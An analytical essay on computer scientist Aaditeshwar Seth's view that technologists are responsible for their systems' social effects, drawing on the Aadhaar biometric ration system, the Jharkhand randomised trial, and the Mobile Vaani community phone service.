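# Aaditeshwar Seth on what technologists owe to the people their systems affect

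## Who Seth is and why he holds technologists responsible

Aaditeshwar Seth is an Indian computer scientist who argues that the people who make digital systems are morally responsible for what those systems do, above all to the poor. He earned his doctorate at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In 2009 he joined the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi (IIT Delhi), where he is now a professor, and co-founded Gram Vaani, a social enterprise that runs voice-based community media in rural India. His field is ICT4D, the use of information and communication technology (ICT) for social and economic development, mostly in poorer countries. ICT includes phone services, online platforms and digital identity systems.

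Most of his examples come from two systems, Mobile Vaani and Aadhaar. Mobile Vaani is a phone service that Gram Vaani started in 2012 for communities where many people read little and few use the internet. People ring a number and hang up, the system calls them back for free, and they use the keypad to browse audio messages or record their own (Seth 2019, *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology*). Aadhaar is India's national biometric identity system. Ration shops, for instance, use it to check the identity of people collecting subsidised food. Seth treats Mobile Vaani as evidence that a team can steer a technology towards the ends it chose, and Aadhaar as a case where the state did not make that effort.

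In a second essay from the same year, *Ethical Underpinnings in the Design and Management of ICT Projects*, Seth (2019) asks whose values shape a project and at what points. In his book *Technology and (Dis)Empowerment*, Seth (2022) addresses "technologists", by which he means anyone who designs, builds, manages or researches technology. In *A Call to Technologists on Technology and (Dis)Empowerment* (2022), a guest post for the development website ICTworks, he adds students training for such work. The book is a work of exhortation, and the geographer Tim Unwin, who wrote the foreword, counted the word "should" 178 times in 220 pages.

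Seth wants the book to explain the things that shape a technology's effects, so that technologists and the wider society can control them. In the preface, he says it is not a criticism of technology, which he credits with making the world healthier and more connected, or a recipe that will always keep a technologist's work in line with social good. His research has since moved to the CoRE Stack, a set of digital tools that help rural communities adapt to climate change. IIT Delhi's *Congratulations to CoRE Stack* reports that the CoRE Stack reached the last 20 of more than 1,350 entries in a 2026 competition.

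In a summary of the book on IIT Delhi's website, Seth gives three reasons for writing to technologists, even though ministers and regulators have the legal power. As a teacher, he wants computer science students to see that they "cannot simply outsource their morality to regulatory institutions or the markets", and that they should help to shape those institutions. As a practitioner, he found that a system needs continual steering to keep it from doing harm, so whoever designs or runs one takes on responsibility for it. He also thinks technologists currently have unusual power to change things. In *Technology and (dis)empowerment*, a longer version of the summary, he is harsher about the regulators and markets, which he calls "willingly entangled in exploiting the weak".

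He expects technologists to listen because they are workers too. Following Marx, he holds that people relate well to one another when they freely do work that is of real use to others, and he believes that technologists want this for themselves. Even if they do, it is harder to show that they have a duty to the people their systems affect. Many engineers would object that they build tools and other people decide what to do with them.

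### From choices to responsibility

Seth's case against that defence runs roughly as follows.

1. Technical systems can favour one social order over another.
2. Every project embodies choices, in its objectives, in its design and in how its managers run it after release.
3. Those choices express the values of the people who make them.
4. So those people answer for the choices and for what follows from them.

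Seth starts from the work of Langdon Winner, a political theorist whose 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" is the standard reference on the politics of technology. He takes from Winner the idea that technologies can build particular kinds of social order, especially when authoritarian governments or large corporations wield them. He then looks for the choices behind a technology. Facebook, for example, wrote one set of community standards and enforced them centrally, whereas Reddit gave tools and guidance to the volunteers who run its separate forums. Seth reads Facebook's choice as distrust of its users, which is hard to reconcile with the company's stated aim of giving people the power to build community. He concludes that the ethical system behind a platform is "nothing other than the values of these people", meaning those who build and manage it.

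This separates him from Winner, who he says leaves out the period after release, when designers and managers who are willing to learn can still change what they made. He has a similar complaint about value-sensitive design, a method in which designers build chosen values, such as privacy, into a system from the start. Those built-in values limit what people can do with the system, whereas in Seth's framework the values belong to the project team, which has to keep applying them and may lose them as colleagues leave or the company grows.

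Seth cites two older writers in support. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), published an open letter, "A Scientist Rebels", refusing to share his technical work with what Seth calls "irresponsible militarists". Seth concludes from it that scientists must stay involved in what happens to their inventions and must not be naive about who wants them. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody can be sure how new technologies will affect future generations. Seth takes this as a reason for people to monitor what a technology does and keep revising the rules for its use.

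Jonas suits the purpose better because his advice at least applies to people who stay. Wiener's refusal was a way of leaving, and it had force because he personally had knowledge the military wanted. If an engineer on a team of four hundred refuses, the employer can usually find someone else.

The weakest step in Seth's argument is inferring technologists' values from their choices. As his own organisation, Gram Vaani, grew, its moderators made fewer calls to help users record better messages, and its engineers became slower to add help features. Seth attributes this largely to staff losing contact with users and, as a result, empathy for them, but he grants that competing priorities and tight resources arguably played a part. If he cannot fully separate indifference from lack of money in a company he co-founded, he is poorly placed to do so at Facebook, which he knows from news reports.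 His argument doesn't need this step, though, because a team that chose to cut the help calls is responsible for that choice whatever its motive.

### Pitt's neutrality thesis and the low bridges

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt is an unusually explicit defender of the opposing view. In Sybren Heyndels's reconstruction (*Technology and Neutrality*, 2023), Pitt argues that if artefacts contained moral values, we would have to be able to identify those values empirically, and that we cannot. He concludes that artefacts contain no moral values and never could.

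Pitt challenges his opponents to point to the value in the blueprint of an overpass. The blueprint gives numbers for the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks either number as a prejudice. The same is true of the finished bridge. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Boaz Miller quotes Pitt as asking of these values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" Pitt's example of a university football stadium is harder for opponents to answer. The president sees the stadium as a mark of prestige, the players see a step towards a professional career, and the students see all that is good about the university. If the stadium holds values, whose are they? At its strongest, the thesis is that once we have described the values of makers and users, we explain nothing more by attributing values to the object too.

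Pitt chose an overpass because of Winner's most famous example. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who planned New York's roads and parks for decades, had the bridges over the Long Island parkways built too low for buses to keep Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, away from the beaches. Later scholars disputed this account. Bernward Joerges, in *Do Politics have Artefacts*, says the story "turns out to be counterfactual", a parable that became doctrine through retelling. Buses could reach the beaches by many other roads. Bruno Latour (2022) accepts that the bridges are so low that trucks and buses still run into them, but asks what it could mean to say that a bridge "embodies" anything political.

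Moses matters less to this debate than the amount of argument about him suggests. Heyndels points out that Pitt's thesis says artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single counterexample would refute it, even an imaginary one. Real ones exist, such as city benches with spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping on them. Heyndels argues that Pitt fails to find the values because he describes artefacts only in the terms of physics. An artefact also has a function, and we can judge a hammer good or bad by how well it serves that function, a standard that physics doesn't provide for a lump of steel. Historians and sociologists discover functions by ordinary research, and where a function is itself cruel or protective, they have found the value too.

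Under Miller's stricter test, an artefact embodies a value if its function carries that value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The spiked bench easily meets this test, but Moses's bridges meet it only if there was no other good reason to build them low, which is close to what the historians are arguing about.

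This reply seems sound for benches but is less convincing for a phone line or a social network, which people use for so many purposes that Pitt's question about the stadium applies again. Heyndels does allow for harmful functions that nobody intended, citing Miller's example of an HP camera that, in 2009, tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. In *The Ethics of Technology*, Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) assess a further exchange in this dispute, between Pitt and David Morrow.

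Seth could accept everything Pitt says about bridges with little damage to his own argument, because he places the values in the team. If only people have values, then the people who set the height of the bridge had them and acted on them. But Seth cannot accept a separate claim that engineers often treat as part of neutrality, that responsibility passes entirely to the user. That claim is more plausible for a knife-maker, whose involvement ends with the sale, than for a platform operator, who is still setting the rules and receiving complaints while the harm takes place.

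### The problem of many hands

The engineer has a better excuse, which is that hundreds of people produced the outcome and none of them controlled it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. We usually hold people responsible for a harm if they knew or should have known about it and could have done something that made a difference. In a large organisation, perhaps nobody meets both conditions.

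Seth answers partly with numbers: a handful of people run platforms that millions or billions use, so fewer people share the responsibility than it seems. That is a fair point about founders and senior managers. It doesn't show that a student or an engineer who maintains one small component is responsible, and if anything it excuses them. Seth's broad definition of a technologist hides this difference. Responsibility ought to rise with control, and a chief executive has far more control than a new graduate.

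His other material, about ignorance, is more useful. At Gram Vaani, the field staff met users and sympathised with their difficulties, but the engineers rarely met them and seemed to lose that sympathy as the teams separated. News reports described a similar problem at Facebook, where signs of misuse were not properly considered across teams. Seth also cites evidence that some firms deliberately keep engineers apart from the business staff who can see what is going wrong. He calls such arrangements "moral buffers" in his summary for IIT Delhi.

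Engineers have a partial excuse if their employer has arranged for them not to know, but the excuse is much weaker for an engineer who knows that companies work like this and deliberately never asks. Heyndels argues more generally that some ignorance is culpable, and that people who create new technologies for wide use have a heavy responsibility to assess the possible harm.

Seth's evidence supports a limited duty for ordinary engineers to find out what their work does, report what they find, and press for changes together with others who have found the same. It does not show that they are to blame for everything a platform does. He mentions that when Facebook's leaders fell short on misinformation, a few employees set up their own taskforce. People well below the top can evidently start such efforts, though starting a taskforce is not the same as fixing the problem.

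### Foresight and control

Technologists can meet even the smaller duty only if they can learn of a harm in time and act on it. The best-known reason to doubt that they can is a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology has spread, and changing it is expensive and contentious.

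Seth replies that much of the relevant knowledge already exists. Platforms tend to fail in familiar ways. Better-off people capture them, some groups never get access, and complaints go unresolved. Even before anyone knows what form these problems will take, a team can build in ways to hear about them and correct them. His evidence is Mobile Vaani, whose team began with a clear theory of how the service would bring about social development. "We were wrong," he says. After years of adjustment, the team got reasonably close to what it had wanted.

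The team did not foresee the problems but was able to bring them under control. This helps Seth's argument, because it means he needs to assume only that a team can notice harm while it is still able to change course. But it is one case, and the people who noticed the problems also ran the organisation and had social development as their goal. Seth warns that his examples come from platforms where users share content with one another, and that the argument may not carry over to other ICTs. In his companion essay, however, he extends his framework to ICT projects generally, because he thinks teams conceive and run them in much the same way.

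Seth argues by elimination that control of these systems falls to the people who use them and the people who produce them. Investors want growth and profit, and near-monopolies have weakened competition. Governments have reasons to stay friendly with large technology firms, including surveillance, propaganda and the chance to promise voters quick improvements. Even a willing regulator may not keep pace, and in 2019 Seth saw no strong evidence that one could.

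Seth's argument by elimination can show that the other candidates for responsibility are weak without showing that engineers are strong ones. He concedes that work beyond the engineering is costly, prone to error and a possible threat to the firm's finances. An engineer may well see the harm in time but have no authority to correct it. The most Seth can reasonably ask of that engineer is to try to get some authority. Few engineers could get it alone, so his argument about individual conscience leads him to collective action.

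## Choosing a project by its purpose and its effect on power

Technologists need to agree on what they want a project to do before they can act together. In his book summary for IIT Delhi, Seth says that a project should state its ends as well as its means. Many projects state only means, such as protecting privacy or doing no harm, and leave open what the technology is supposed to achieve. Seth compares such a project to a ship without a compass, which could end up in many places, some of them bad.

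Seth objects to "do no harm" rules for two reasons. First, they permit a great deal of useless work. His preface describes technologists who are more excited by predicting the success of adverts than by the problem of poverty. Second, a team can follow every rule in its ethics statement and still build technology that comes to favour the powerful. Unless someone decides that a tool should serve the weak, the people with the money and education to get hold of it will benefit first, and some will have it designed for their own purposes.

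Seth instead proposes aiming for power-based equality, which means that a project should reduce inequalities of power among the people it affects and never add to them. He cites Unwin, who argues that technologists should design only for the poor, and the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who sees the purpose of justice as showing how to remove the processes that keep producing injustice. The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar case in terms of people's freedoms. Seth also accepts Sen's criticism of John Rawls, who asked people to choose fair rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. A designer behind that veil would not know how badly off the users are, and so may not give them what they need to catch up.

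The ban on adding to inequality is easier to defend than the demand to reduce it. A better thermometer for vaccine fridges might save many lives without changing anyone's power. Seth wants technologists to direct their labour "singularly" towards empowering the weak, which, taken literally, would rule out the thermometer. His standard is more plausible for technologies that obviously shift power, such as welfare systems and large platforms, and these are the ones he writes about.

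### Three ways to disempower people

Seth defines power as an actor's ability "to continue to successfully influence their environment according to their will". The influence has to last, so a shopkeeper who cheats a customer and then loses his licence has little power in this sense, while one has a lot if he cheats every month and his customers can do nothing about it.

He traces most of the disempowerment he has seen to three patterns. One is standardised state control, an idea he takes from the political scientist James Scott. Governments simplify social life so that they can see and manage it, and the resulting programmes leave people no room to solve their own problems. When the Indian government set up internet kiosks in villages, it gave the operators a standard blueprint. This kept them from adding services or working around technical faults, and several kiosks became unsustainable.

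Seth gave a more recent example, India's rural jobs scheme, in an interview with the journalist Venkatesh Kannaiah, *Tech should be for empowerment, not exclusion* (Kannaiah, 2025). The scheme paid villagers for public works such as digging pits for mango trees. The state had introduced technology to prevent corruption, but workers were expected to log attendance at fixed times, and women often need flexible hours for this work. Photo uploads also failed where the network was poor, which delayed people's pay. Seth gives no figures for how many workers lost pay, so the case illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

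Another pattern is competition among people who start out unequal. Microfinance lenders who watch only their financial results, for example, spend little effort helping borrowers use their loans well, so the more skilled borrowers pull further ahead. Seth includes cash transfers and universal basic income here too, because they support individuals instead of collective efforts. That seems too quick, because a family that receives cash no longer depends on one shopkeeper for its food, which ought to count in favour of cash on Seth's own definition of power.

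The last pattern, which he takes largely from Marx, is that capital concentrates and its owners use their wealth to weaken regulation. He thinks the three patterns reinforce one another. State programmes make people and transactions easier to record, which opens new markets. Unequal competition concentrates the gains from those markets, and the winners use their money to keep regulators away. His example in *Bringing back the ‘Public’ in Digital Public Goods* (2022), an essay for The India Forum, is the India Stack, a set of digital services built around Aadhaar. The Stack helped lenders reach poor customers. Seth accepts that this credit may be safer in some ways than a village moneylender's, but says it exposed borrowers to distant companies that spend too little on consumer protection.

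Seth selected the cases behind these patterns, and most of them are failures. One success in his essay doesn't fit the patterns well. He says that services telling farmers the market price of their crops have helped them bargain with traders. Those farmers compete as individuals in a market, and the technology helped them by correcting one inequality within it.

### The modelling method

To find such problems in a particular project, Seth proposes drawing a model of it. The team lists four things:

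1. the *actors*, who may be people, organisations or the technology itself;
2. the *resources* each actor has, such as information, know-how or the right to veto a decision;
3. the *activities* that actors perform for one another;
4. the *decision functions*, which are the rules that determine whether an activity goes ahead.

The team then examines the resulting network for three warning signs. If removing one actor or link would cut many people off, power is probably concentrated there. If a few actors hold most of the resources, the project is likely to make them stronger. The third sign is that people affected by a powerful actor's decisions have no path back to that actor, such as an appeal or exposure in the local media.

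Seth wants teams to use these models to compare designs before they build anything, and to update them once people are using the system. He doesn't claim that the models predict behaviour. A team could later add equations and simulate changes over time. He sketches a model of a community media service, which gains influence as its audience grows and earns more trust with every complaint it helps to resolve. He thinks a model is meant to raise questions, and writing this one down immediately raised some he couldn't answer, such as how much credibility the service needs before officials respond to it.

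The method treats technology as an actor because a technology can hold power, as when a machine decides who gets food. Under Seth's rule, a team should give power to a technology only if doing so reduces inequality of power in the wider system. That includes inequality between the technology and its users, between its owners and its users, and among the users. For example, a system that uses farm sensors to recommend what to plant may have too little local data to be right, its owner may pass the data to traders or insurers, and perhaps only large farmers can afford it. Seth would have the system explain its recommendation and leave the decision to the farmer. When a technology does make the decision, people need an explanation and a way to appeal.

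### A ration shop, worked through

Suppose a village has one ration shop, and the shopkeeper may hand over subsidised grain only after the Aadhaar system has matched a customer's fingerprint. Under this decision function, a household gets grain if it is entitled to it *and* the match succeeds.

| Actor | What it controls | Who in the village can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Its entitlement, and whatever it knows about correcting errors | The shopkeeper and the Aadhaar system |
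| Shopkeeper | The grain and the machine | Nobody |
| Aadhaar system | The fingerprint records and the match | Nobody |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 households, 3% fail authentication in a given month, so the shop refuses 30. If a trusted village worker can approve 80% of the failures, 24 of those households get their grain and 6 do not. Seth has argued for something like this. He points out that poor people already ask social workers and officials for help with Aadhaar, but the system gives these helpers no formal role, so their help is informal and insecure.

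The same 3% monthly error rate can have very different effects, depending on which households the failures affect. If failures struck at random each month, about 306 of the 1,000 households would lose a month's grain at least once in a year. If failures affected the same 30 households every month, perhaps because manual work had worn down their members' fingerprints, those households would get no grain all year.

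It also leaves out the shopkeeper. He can tell a household that the machine rejected them when it didn't, and they have no easy way to check. He can also give grain to someone whose fingerprint did fail, as a favour to be returned. Seth cites reports of shopkeepers doing both. All 1,000 households therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with him, including the 970 whose fingerprints work, and better scanners would not change that. The village worker would weaken the shopkeeper's position, because a household he turned away could go to the worker instead. But the worker could start trading approvals for favours, so the model needs a check on the worker too.

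In *Overcoming Paradigms That Disempower* (2022), a later chapter of the book, Seth gives technologists 17 questions to ask about their work and proposes Social Impact Statements for projects. In the foreword, Unwin recommends sticking the questions on office walls.

### The Jharkhand trial

Much of the evidence behind Seth's criticism of Aadhaar came from the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera, whom he thanks in the book for helping to shape Gram Vaani's work. A randomised trial in the state of Jharkhand provides a more independent test. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received fingerprint machines. Shops in 87 sub-districts got the machines early, from August 2016, and the other 45 sub-districts served as a comparison. The researchers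 matched official records of the grain sent to shops with repeated surveys of 3,840 beneficiaries to measure leakage, the value of the grain that the state sent out but beneficiaries never received.

Fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage, which stood at 20% in the comparison areas. They doubled unsuccessful trips to the shop and raised the chance of getting nothing in a given month by 2.4 percentage points, equivalent to nearly 300,000 people. This average increase is only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The harm fell mostly on the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the trial began. These households tended to be poorer and less educated, and their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 percentage points.

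In July 2017 the state began "reconciliation," using the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have and sending that much less. The value of grain sent to shops in the comparison areas, which by then had machines too, fell by 19%. About 78% of that fall was reduced leakage, and beneficiaries bore the other 22%. In the areas that had received machines early, the fall was 37%, and beneficiaries bore about a third of it. The state paused reconciliation after four months because shopkeepers and beneficiaries hated it, then brought it back the following year. In the published version of their paper (2025), Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

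Several of these findings support Seth. In his essay for The India Forum, he says that the government traded one kind of error for another, excluding eligible people to stop payments to ineligible ones, because it assumed that leakage came from identity fraud. In Jharkhand this assumption was mostly wrong. Before the reform, 15% of beneficiaries got nothing in a given month, and Muralidharan and colleagues found that at most 3% of these were "ghosts", people who existed only on paper. The rest were mostly real people who said they could not collect their grain. Fingerprinting also failed to stop shopkeepers from giving people less grain than they signed for. The machines printed receipts and read out each transaction in Hindi at an adjustable volume, but many customers reported getting no receipt or hearing nothing.

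Other findings fit Seth's argument less well. He blames poor rural internet connections for some of the exclusion, but the effects were no worse where connections were weak. He also contrasts Aadhaar with a village where neighbours help one another to claim benefits. The old paper system in Jharkhand did let neighbours collect grain for each other, but some shopkeepers kept their customers' ration cards, and many people were already going without. Shopkeepers who got machines early reported 18% lower profits and expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72%. The reform moved some power from shopkeepers to the state, and a fair application of Seth's model would have to include that as well as the harm to the poor.

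The trial also bears on whether the fault lay in Aadhaar's design or in how the state ran it. Seth says the centralised design itself works against equality of power. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the exclusion to management. Households without a linked card had no effective manual override, and the state held shopkeepers responsible for grain that had gone missing before reconciliation began. They estimate that a clean start would have cut leakage by 77% without reducing what people received. They compare this with Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced biometric payment cards over several years with plenty of manual overrides, and leakage fell without harm to beneficiaries. In a review of both studies, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar begin their policy suggestions with safeguards.

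In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze et al. called the economists' summaries of their results misleading and argued that the brief episode of reconciliation did not much change the diagnosis of "pain without gain". The trial's results support that diagnosis for fingerprint checks without reconciliation. Reconciliation did reduce leakage, though few of the people it harmed would have accepted the trade-off.

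So Andhra Pradesh is evidence against Seth's claim about centralised design, but it supports his view that people need some way to bypass the machine, since an override is the kind of check he looks for.

### The government's case and the system since

The government had a real problem to solve, since a national estimate for 2011–12 found that 42% of ration grain went astray. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed it to require Aadhaar for benefits, provided that people had another way to claim when Aadhaar failed. Officials point to lower spending on welfare programmes since Aadhaar was introduced, but spending also falls when eligible people go hungry, so the savings alone don't show that Aadhaar reduced theft. The Wire reported that the three economists also found, from a sample survey in Jharkhand, that close to 88% of the ration cards the state had cancelled, supposedly to remove nonexistent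 recipients, belonged to genuine households.

The system now covers nearly everyone who uses ration shops. According to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*, 99.8% of the shops have electronic machines. If those figures are right, few households are still in the position that caused most of the harm from fingerprint checks in Jharkhand, and it would be a mistake to apply the trial's estimates to 2026. But a linked card does not guarantee that its owner gets the grain.

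Two recent changes respond to failures of biometric checks. One district put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration shops for elderly people and labourers whose fingerprints no longer scan, the newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported in June 2026. Anyone who has had a lens put in since enrolling must update their Aadhaar record first. In October 2026 the Ministry of Social Justice issued rules for its own schemes that let people use other documents when they have no Aadhaar number or the biometric check fails, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that month. The second change is closer to what Seth wants because it gives people a route that doesn't depend on a biometric check, but it doesn't cover the ration shops, since that ministry doesn't run them.

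Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reports that the central government planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" cards from October and give holders three months to reactivate them through an electronic identity check. Some of these cards probably belong to people who have died or no longer want the grain. But after what happened in Jharkhand, the government ought to find out how many do before disabling them, because a card can also look inactive when its owner has repeatedly been unable to collect the grain.

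### Who chooses the ends

In an essay for The India Forum, Seth considers what the state might have built instead. The essay is about digital public goods, which are software, platforms and data that anyone may use and that are meant to serve public welfare. He suggests a service through which people could track their entitlements and get an answer to a complaint within a guaranteed time. Officials could also have used Aadhaar's records to find and help people who had stopped receiving benefits. This last idea is attractive because it needs little new technology, since officials could use the same records that mark a card as inactive to decide whom to visit.

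Seth does not think it is enough to call a system open or inclusive. He, Vitagliano and colleagues argue in *A Governance Framework for Digital Public Infrastructure* that builders often fail to put such principles into practice. IT for Change's *Recovering the ‘Public’ in India’s Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* is harsher, concluding from work on health and agriculture that companies are capturing the gains from these systems.

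But Seth, a professor in Delhi, could himself be accused of deciding what villagers need, as he accuses the state of doing. He answers that communities should choose the values through local democratic discussion, with priority for the most marginalised. His suggestion that they might have preferred help with crop insurance or climate change to easier loans may be right, but it is still his guess. Communities also do not always want equality. If most of a village prefers a committee without its lowest castes, Seth has to choose between the village's preference and power-based equality. His insistence on the marginalised suggests he would choose equality, in which case villagers would decide only how to pursue it.

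Seth says that he does not prescribe an ethical system and that a project team might be utilitarian or Kantian, but he calls power-based equality a "universal value" that every team should adopt. A strict utilitarian team could not adopt it, because such a team would accept a somewhat more powerful shopkeeper in return for enough extra grain overall. Seth attributes this kind of reasoning to Aadhaar's designers, who he says treat the millions of people it fails as a minor statistical error. So he does prescribe part of an ethical system, and he would do better to say so and defend it.

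Seth himself raises an objection to the modelling method. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in 1973 that social problems are "wicked", meaning that planners never solve them for good and have to keep solving them again. Seth replies that teams can improve their models by adding detail and local context, but this doesn't help much when people disagree about what the problem is. An official worried about theft and a mother worried about feeding her family would draw different diagrams of the same ration shop, and more detail would not make them agree. A simple diagram could have shown officials in Jharkhand that households without linked cards had no way to get their grain, but the state needed surveys to find out how much of their lost income shopkeepers would take back from customers.

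Seth criticises governments for making society "legible" in order to control it, but his own model is meant to make power relations legible to project teams, an irony he doesn't mention. Whether this is the same mistake depends on who draws the diagram. He discusses PowerCube and NetMap, two existing tools that communities use to map power for themselves, and finds them less rigorous than his own. But even if a villager's map is less precise than an engineer's, the villager may well know things about the shopkeeper that the engineer does not.

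## Managing a system after release with its users

Much of what villagers know about a system only comes out once they are using it. This is one reason Seth thinks that even careful design cannot secure good outcomes by itself. Seth (2020), in *The Limits of Design in Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology*, traces much of the harm to the "socio-technological interface", the boundary between a system as engineers build it and the social conditions that shape its use. Testing a prototype reveals little about these conditions, which include women sharing phones with their families, higher castes objecting to hearing from lower ones, and officials ignoring complaints.

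Seth criticises ethics by design, the approach of building values such as privacy or fairness into a system before release. He accepts the values but worries that a team that has built them in will feel safe and stop looking for problems. He argues that even perfectly unbiased designers would produce unequal results, because people who are good with phones get more out of a phone service, and somebody has to train the others after release. Seth admits that this is not a novel insight, since organisations have always had staff to manage their technology. But he complains that researchers mostly study prototypes and have written much less about what to do after release.

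In his interview with Kannaiah, Seth described a public health project in which village health workers reported vaccine schedules and shortages. The data went to managers, but the workers didn't get it back in a form that would have helped them call families before vaccination day. A better design could have prevented this problem, but asking the workers after six months whether the system was useful to them would also have revealed it.

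### Three layers and a test

Seth divides a project into three layers:

- *Objectives* state what the project is for and the steps by which it should get there.
- *Design* covers the user interface, the data and algorithms, and the relationships among the people and organisations around the system.
- *Deployment management* means watching how people use the system, helping those who can't, setting rules of conduct and sending what the team learns back into the design.

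He puts a single set of values, held by the project team, beneath all three layers, so that people who meet an unforeseen problem at any layer will settle it on the same grounds. Suppose fraudsters are cheating the less experienced customers of a mobile-money company. Some staff want to run workshops, some want software that detects fraud, and others would let customers learn from their losses. A commitment to equality rules out the last option, since the losses would fall on the weakest customers. It doesn't decide between workshops and software, so shared values seem to help a team rule out options more than choose one.

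Seth also uses the layers to test whether a team's choices at each one match the values it professes. Facebook's stated aim is to give people the power to build community. Seth points out that the company never explained how easier communication would do this. Its design gave group administrators only coarse moderation tools. After release, according to news reports, its staff may have failed to notice misuse, report it to colleagues or treat it as urgent. Together with the centrally written community standards, this is a poor match for the stated aim.

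Reddit does better on this test, although in 2015 the company could still fire a popular employee without asking its volunteer moderators. They protested, and Seth cites the protest as a sign that they felt the site was theirs.

The test is better at detecting hypocrisy than harm. A company that openly set out to maximise the hours people spend on its app, and pursued that aim at every layer, would pass. To condemn that company, Seth needs his separate principle of power-based equality. Vague aims also make the test harder to fail, which gives companies a reason to keep their aims vague.

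### What Seth takes from earlier methods

Seth shares the democratic aims of participatory design, a tradition that began in Scandinavia. Future users help design a system and try to reach agreement. The designers train them to take part properly and pay attention to differences in power, such as those between employers and workers in a factory. But Seth says that practitioners still concentrate on getting the design right. He also thinks the method is too slow for commercial platforms, which need to gain users quickly to attract the next round of funding.

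Rapid growth makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because it shortens the time when a platform is still easy to change. After that, people who prefer things as they are can argue that the system is too hard to change. Seth's plan to build in ways of correcting problems from the start can work only if corrections remain practical as the system grows.

Seth takes from value-sensitive design the idea that a team should state its values openly. He finds that people who use this approach have mostly built in features such as data privacy and informed consent, which are the same everywhere and don't help a manager with a local dispute. Action research comes closest to what he wants after release, because researchers keep changing a project in response to experience and the community takes part in every decision. But he doubts that commercial firms would accept its pace. He offers his own management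 processes as a "more realistic strategy" and suggests that outsiders might be able to verify that a company follows them.

Seth was also influenced by the economist E.F. Schumacher, who argued for "appropriate" technology that is cheap, small in scale and simple enough for local people to run. Schumacher's best-known book, *Small is Beautiful*, is first on the reading list on Seth's website, and Seth's research group is called Appropriate Computing Technologies for Development. Mobile Vaani fits the description well, since people can use it with a basic phone and without being able to read. Its history also shows that much work remains after a team has chosen an appropriate technology.

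### How Mobile Vaani changed

Most men in the first villages could make and answer calls, but few had ever used an automated phone menu. A radio-like service that they could speak on was also new to them. Staff found that in-person demonstrations worked best but were too expensive to do everywhere, so they tried paying users to train other users. According to Seth, people claimed the money for training strangers whose numbers they had got from phone shops and spam databases.

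The team then recruited volunteers from the keenest early users and covered their expenses. The volunteers found uses that the team had not planned. In one place they got agricultural institutes to answer farmers' questions, and in another they arranged careers advice for young callers. But many had joined hoping for an income and left when they saw the stipend. A few field staff also could not keep up with dozens of volunteers across a state.

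The team split each state's service into district clubs with their own phone numbers, borrowing from the way trade unions federate. Each club's volunteers meet every month and elect a coordinator, who deals with the field staff. Part of the volunteers' pay depends on how many active users the club has, and they divide that part equally. The rest depends on each volunteer's own recordings and outreach. Seth reports that volunteer departures fell to almost zero and that the team has repeated the model in thirty places.

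Volunteers had considerable power over who used the service and for what, and some favoured their own groups and causes. Volunteers from human rights organisations discouraged people from recording folk songs, because they thought the service was for holding officials to account. Others trained a chosen few, or spoke on behalf of less educated callers instead of letting them record. In one club, conflict broke out when the volunteers elected a coordinator of lower social standing. Moitra, Kumar and Seth (2021), in *An Analysis of Impact Pathways arising from a Mobile-based Community Media Platform*, report that some members of dominant castes wanted to keep lower-caste people off the service, supposedly because they could not speak clearly.

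Users recorded complaints about such incidents on the service or made them to visiting staff. The team responded by selecting volunteers more rigorously and recruiting them from a wider range of castes and classes. By 2020 Seth considered these incidents rare. Moitra and colleagues are less optimistic and call the underlying prejudices "unresolvable knots".

Women remained hard to reach. Many had no phone of their own, and male volunteers could not easily approach them. The team started an all-women club with energetic volunteers, but it attracted few users because the volunteers could not travel freely. Reaching women at meetings of their savings groups worked much better. But the poorest women's groups met irregularly because their members were working or had migrated for work, so the service missed the women who probably had the most to gain.

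The team also had trouble keeping its promise that volunteers would help resolve problems with welfare and public services. When some grievances went unresolved, users were disappointed, and the team explained that Mobile Vaani was not a complaints helpline and could not guarantee a result. The explanation was honest, but it scaled back what the team had originally promised.

At its peak, Mobile Vaani handled more than 10,000 calls a day and reached 100,000 people a month, before a shortage of funds forced it to shrink. Its size matters for the Collingridge dilemma because the team had only dozens of volunteers to reorganise when it made its biggest correction, the district clubs. The service is good evidence that a committed team can steer a system of this size, but it doesn't show whether anyone could do the same with a platform that has a billion users.

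### The five processes

In his 2019 essay, Seth derives five management processes from this experience.

1. *Federation*: divide the platform into smaller communities that can find their own uses for it, as the clubs did.
2. *Feedback*: take complaints, track which groups are missing, and learn what users want.
3. *Incentives*: reward users or their representatives for helping to run the platform, through solidarity and social purpose as well as money.
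4. *Training*: find the people who cannot use the technology and teach them, or have someone use it with them.
5. *Offline work*: do whatever else the promised result requires, such as pursuing a grievance with an official.

The 2020 list drops offline work and adds "signaling", which means showing users what conduct is acceptable, mainly through moderation. Mobile Vaani's moderators listen to every recording before they publish it, and only 0.5% of their rejections are for objectionable content. Seth attributes this to the respectful norms the team set early on. Another likely reason is that callers know a moderator will listen first and that the system has their phone number.

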